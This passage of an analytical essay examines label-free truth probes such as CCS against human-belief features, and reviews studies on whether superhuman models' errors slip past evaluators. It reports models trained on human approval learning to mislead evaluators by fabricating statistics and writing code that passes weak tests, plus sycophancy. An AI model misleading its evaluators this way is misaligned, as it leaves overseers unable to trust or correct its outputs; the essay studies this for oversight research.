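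To check the finding, Goodfire built a simple classifier that used fragment lengths but no activations from Pleiades. Goodfire selected 11 of 2,478 measurements using data from the original 81 people, then tested the classifier on 25 people from a separate study.

| Measurements used | AUROC on the 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
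| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The classifier that used all three kinds of measurement scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, which is about chance, so it doesn't seem to detect brain disease in general.

This is a good kind of check because it doesn't require trusting the model. Anyone can measure fragment lengths in new patients and see whether the link holds. The evidence so far is thin. With 25 people, the intervals are so wide that fragment length may be no better than methylation. Goodfire also points out that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease, and that validation in larger groups is still under way. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

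The search started from labels, in the form of doctors' diagnoses, but those labels didn't include the finding that fragment length matters. The model narrowed down thousands of possible signals, and people could then test the result with ordinary statistics. A general pattern like this one is easier to test than a single fact, which may have no implications to check beyond the fact itself.

### Label-free search in networks that never read text

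Burns was working in 2022 on the tests on Go programs that Christiano asked for, but there seem to be no published results for Go or any other game.

The closest work looks for concepts instead of truth. McGrath and colleagues made a first attempt by breaking AlphaZero's activations into components without using labels, and some of these components were related to its choice of moves. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) found interpretable features in superhuman chess programs and linked them to the programs' plans, but a person still has to work out what each feature means. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) looks for such patterns in both games.

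One obstacle is that CCS needs a statement and its negation, and a game network takes only positions as input. Showing it the same board twice, once with each player to move, doesn't supply such a pair. The claim "the player to move is winning" can be true both times, because in a tense position whoever moves first may win. A probe that obeyed the CCS rule would be wrong about such positions.

A developer could instead train a second component to connect sentences to the network's activations. People could supply the right answers for simple sentences about the board, but the component would have to generalise from those examples to the claims that matter, such as why a move no human would consider is good. Like the reporter in the diamond example, it could learn to give the conclusions a strong human player would draw from the board.

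## Which case is more common in superhuman settings, and which does more harm?

How common each case is depends on which questions one counts.

People have no opinion about nearly all the facts a model could know. But counting facts this way is almost meaningless, because whoever writes the list can make the no-opinion case as common as they want. For a single compound that nobody has made, they could list "it melts below 100 °C," "it melts below 101 °C," and so on as separate statements.

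The balance changes if one counts the questions people ask. People usually ask because something depends on the answer, and many already expect a particular answer. For example, a mathematician who publishes a conjecture usually expects it to be true.

Developers who oversee an AI ask narrower questions, such as whether a piece of code is safe to run. Nobody had an opinion about the code before the model wrote it, but an evaluator has to approve or reject it, so they read it and usually form one. If the evaluator is confident and wrong, and the model has the right answer, this counts as a misconception about one program.

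### A thousand outputs

Suppose evaluators judge whether each of 1,000 outputs from a superhuman model is correct. They are confidently right about 800, confidently wrong about 20, and have no view on 180. The table shows how many outputs four methods would classify correctly.

| Method | People are right (800) | Misconceptions (20) | No view (180) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy people, and toss a coin where they have no view | 800 | 0 | 90 | 89% |
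| Correct the misconceptions, but still toss a coin where people have no view | 800 | 20 | 90 | 91% |
| Copy people, but find the truth where they have no view | 800 | 0 | 180 | 98% |
| Find the truth everywhere | 800 | 20 | 180 | 100% |

Correcting every misconception raises the first method's score by only 2 percentage points, while answering the questions people have no view on raises it by 9. A method can therefore repeat every human mistake and still score 98%.

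A developer can't score outputs that nobody can judge, so they may keep only those with a confident verdict. On the 820 outputs that remain, copying people scores 97.6%. This looks much better than 89%, but all the remaining errors are misconceptions.

The filter also changes what a label-free search is likely to find. As in the example with 100 questions, suppose the human-belief feature is at 0.5 where people have no view, while a truth probe always gives 0.95 and 0.05. Over all 1,000 outputs, the total CCS loss is 45 for the human-belief feature and 2.5 for the truth probe. Over the 820 left after filtering, the totals are 0 and 2.05, so CCS now favours the human-belief feature.

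Even if evaluators make only 20 errors in 820 verdicts, all 20 could be of the most harmful kind, approving unsafe outputs. Canavan and colleagues point out that most examples available for training a detector of malicious code are likely to be harmless. Suppose 40 of the 820 outputs are unsafe, and the evaluators approve 20 of these but judge every other output correctly. Their verdicts are 97.6% accurate, but they miss half of the unsafe outputs.

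### Training on human approval

Training can change how common each case is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the original model is trained to get high predicted ratings. A wrong answer that people approve of gets as high a reward as a right one, so training could produce more outputs that evaluators confidently misjudge.

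Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks:

- In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each output.
- In the programming task, a model wrote code to solve a problem. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

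The researchers knew which outputs were correct because people without time limits had agreed on the answers to the reading questions, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each. They trained the reading model with two reward models, one based on judgments of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because the students also relied on a few simple tests.

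| Task and reward | Increase in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. The trained reading model made up evidence, including statistics, that people found more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its incorrect programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. When the researchers rewarded real correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

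A wrong verdict is a misconception only if the evaluator is confident. After the model's training, readers more often approved wrong answers with 100% confidence, while the students' additional mistakes were mainly at 75%. But the evaluators had no financial reason to admit ignorance. In the programming task, a fully confident verdict earned $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong, and "unsure" earned $2. A student guessing at random would make $5 on average by claiming to be certain. Wen and colleagues discouraged "unsure" on purpose and warn against treating the confidence ratings as true probabilities. Some of the apparent misconceptions may therefore have been guesses.

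### The dispute over the reading task

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll challenged the study in an ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the study's training code cut the texts so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model wasn't given the text, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right.

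They then repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer language model, and gave both the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or test the other two settings.

The original researchers reply in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They say they withheld the text from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document, and that many developers cut long inputs.

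Both sides have a point, because the experiments represent different situations.

| Experiment | Does the model see the full text? | Does the reward model see it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Rarely | No | Approval rises and accuracy hardly changes |
| Repeated with full texts | Yes | Yes | Accuracy rises to 72% |
| Repeated with the cuts restored | Rarely | No | Accuracy stays near chance, but the model doesn't trade accuracy for reward |
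| Not run by either team | Yes | No | Unknown |

The last row most closely resembles overseeing a superhuman model, where the model knows the answer and the evaluator can't check it. In the original experiment, the model usually couldn't have known the answer either, so its convincing errors weren't misconception cases.

The programming task comes closer to the missing experiment. The model saw roughly two-thirds of the problems in full and the rest cut off, while its reward depended on only two easy tests. Chandna and colleagues note that a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect in this task. The rise from 29.6% to 47.9% is therefore the study's best evidence that training on approval makes people accept more errors. It is unclear whether the model knew that its programs were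 wrong. A probe that detected deliberately sabotaged code almost perfectly did little better than chance on the models trained for approval.

A separate experiment shows that sycophancy reduces a chatbot's accuracy most when the user is mistaken. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared two versions of a chatbot, one more sycophantic than the other. On prompts that contained a misconception, the more sycophantic version was rated more accurate 23% of the time and the other 68%. On open prompts, the figures were 45% and 52.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

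### What AI settled in mathematics in 2026

The mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 are a rough sample of the questions people ask. Some results confirmed what experts expected. For example, most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis before it was proved with AI in November.

Other results went against expectation. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than n. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts how an OpenAI model disproved this in May using algebraic number theory. Quanta Magazine reports that nobody had successfully applied that branch to the problem before.

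On some questions, experts had no shared expectation to confirm or refute. For example, specialists had long disagreed about whether Thompson's group F has a property called amenability. One of the manuscripts OpenAI released in October proves that it doesn't.

That release covered 372 problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 78 counterexamples, or 21% of the results. That share is only a rough measure of how often experts were wrong, because a general proof can also refute a conjecture, and experts may expect a counterexample.

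*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) lists 38 of the most prominent results. Judging by their titles, 13 prove a named conjecture or a case of one, and 6 refute one. The other 19 answer questions, improve bounds or establish other results, and experts had expectations about many of those too.

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers instead of choosing famous problems. They gave OpenAI models up to three attempts at each conjecture, using stronger models in later attempts and retrying only the conjectures that were still unsolved. The models proposed 125 solutions, and AI reviewers accepted 84% of them.

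| Sample | Conjecture proved | Conjecture refuted | Share refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named conjectures in Xie's list | 13 | 6 | 32% |
| Random conjectures, first attempt | 33 | 49 | 60% |
| Random conjectures, second attempt | 11 | 15 | 58% |
| Random conjectures, third attempt | 11 | 6 | 35% |

Many of the counterexamples from the first two attempts exploit careless wording, which weakens the apparent finding that mathematicians are wrong more often than right. One conjecture was refuted with the trivial group, which has only one element and which the mathematicians who posed the conjecture had probably meant to exclude. About 60% of the accepted counterexamples were ones a specialist would routinely try. In such cases, the mathematicians may have been right about what they meant. A truth probe applied to the printed sentence would correctly classify it as false, and the mathematicians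 might think the probe was mistaken.

The third attempt mostly avoids this problem, since five of its six counterexamples required a choice that wasn't obvious. Its share of refuted conjectures is also close to the share in Xie's list. Perhaps a third of conjectures that are hard to settle turn out to be false, though each estimate is based on fewer than 20 results.

Even that third can't be counted as misconceptions, because people also publish conjectures that they merely find plausible or have hardly tried to prove. The solved problems may also not be typical of the about 4,000 that OpenAI's model attempted, since false conjectures may be easier or harder to settle than true ones.

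Experts' surprise at a result is another poor guide to what they believed. One of the October papers proves a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) had thought "complete science fiction". But anyone who believed the Riemann hypothesis already believed the weaker statement, so the surprise was that someone could prove it.

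If we count every statement instead of every problem, cases where nobody has an opinion reappear. In the first attempts that Jenne and colleagues collected, the median unsuccessful answer contained six lemmas, theorems or similar statements with proofs. So a conjecture that people had an expectation about typically came with about six other statements, and probably nobody had an opinion about most of them.

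Misconceptions are also unusually easy to correct in mathematics, because a proof can convince people who believed the opposite. A probe only labels a claim true or false, so if one had labeled Erdős's conjecture false, mathematicians would probably have concluded that the probe was unreliable.

### When physicians get the diagnosis wrong

A second comparison comes from medicine. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its AI system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI's account of the study, reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time.

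The gap between 83% and 36% means the system was right and the physician wrong at least 47% of the time. Those errors could belong to either case, because accuracy scores count a confident wrong diagnosis and a wrong guess the same way. The difference matters to the patient because a physician who is unsure can order another test or call a specialist, while one who is confidently wrong may start the wrong treatment.

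Very hard cases could produce both kinds of error. A physician may have no opinion about a rare disease they have never seen, but may confidently misdiagnose one that looks like a common illness. To tell these apart, researchers would need to record how sure physicians were before revealing the answer, then count how often the AI was right when a physician was confidently wrong.

### Opinions formed by analogy

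People who have to judge something new soon form an opinion by comparing it with things they know. The students in the approval study had never seen the programs they judged. They often began by looking for familiar kinds of error, such as reading past the end of a list, and wrote a few simple tests. If a program passed, they tended to approve it.

Such rules work well on ordinary programs. But the model trained for approval made fewer of the errors that evaluators usually look for, and it learned to pass simple tests without solving the whole problem. As a result, evaluators went from having no opinion on a question to reaching a wrong verdict within ten minutes.

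In the example with 1,000 outputs, suppose the evaluators look again at the 180 on which they had no view. They form confident opinions on 100 of these by analogy, and 80 of those opinions are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently right | 800 | 880 |
| Confidently wrong | 20 | 40 |
| No view | 180 | 80 |
| Accuracy of copying people, with coin tosses | 89% | 92% |

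The evaluators' extra effort raises accuracy by 3 points but doubles the number of misconceptions. It also leaves the human-belief feature uncertain about fewer outputs. A human simulator would have been confident about those 100 outputs from the start, because it predicts what people will conclude once they have looked.

### The case for each as the greater danger

The argument that human belief will become a weak rival starts from the claim that people will have no opinion on a growing share of outputs. As models improve, evaluators will be able to follow fewer of their outputs. If people had no view on 900 of the 1,000 outputs, a feature that tracks their existing opinions would give uncertain answers on most of the data, and a label-free search would be unlikely to select it.

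CCS can favor the truth probe even if the no-opinion case is uncommon. In the original example, adding 9 of the 180 outputs on which people have no view to the 820 on which they have a confident verdict is enough to give the truth probe a lower CCS loss than the human-belief feature. The developer only has to keep some of these outputs in the search, provided that people have no opinion about them and the model knows the answers. The "I don't know" test relies on the same difference, so both methods fail if the rival feature predicts people's guesses or future conclusions.

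The opposing argument is that the rare misconceptions do more harm because nobody notices them. What people notice depends on both their opinion and the answer they get.

| | The method returns the truth | The method returns the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People have a misconception | People see a disagreement and may reject the method | People see agreement and have no reason to check |
| People have no opinion | People can't confirm the answer without a test | People can't spot the error, but know they are relying on the method |

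A misconception can do harm even when the method works. If a probe correctly classifies a program as unsafe but every evaluator is sure it is safe, they may ignore the result or adjust the probe until its output matches their belief. When people have no opinion, they have no reason to reject a correct answer or to question a wrong one.

Canavan and colleagues describe an application in which misconceptions would be especially dangerous, detecting an AI that breaks the law in ways people wouldn't notice. An evaluator who sees nothing wrong with such behaviour will probably approve it confidently. Their experiments with safe and malicious computer commands suggest that current label-free methods would be a poor safeguard. The methods performed poorly even when half of the training examples were malicious, partly because features such as answer length stood out. They often did worse when only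 1% or none were malicious.

Which case does more harm also depends on what people do when they are unsure. In the example with 40 unsafe outputs, evaluators approve 20 of them because of misconceptions. Evaluators have no view on another 180 outputs. If they hold these back for testing, the outputs cause delays but no accidents, so any accidents come from the misconceptions. If deadlines force them to approve all 180, lack of knowledge lets through more unsafe outputs than misconceptions do when more than 20 of the 180 (about 11%) are unsafe.

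Holding outputs back becomes harder as models improve. With 900 outputs that nobody can judge, a developer who waited for tests would lose most of the benefit of the model. If the developer approved them all, the no-opinion case would let through more than 20 unsafe outputs if more than 2.2% of them were unsafe. But the developer would know which outputs people had taken on trust, and could test a random sample of them. To find the misconceptions, the developer would have to test outputs that every evaluator was sure about.
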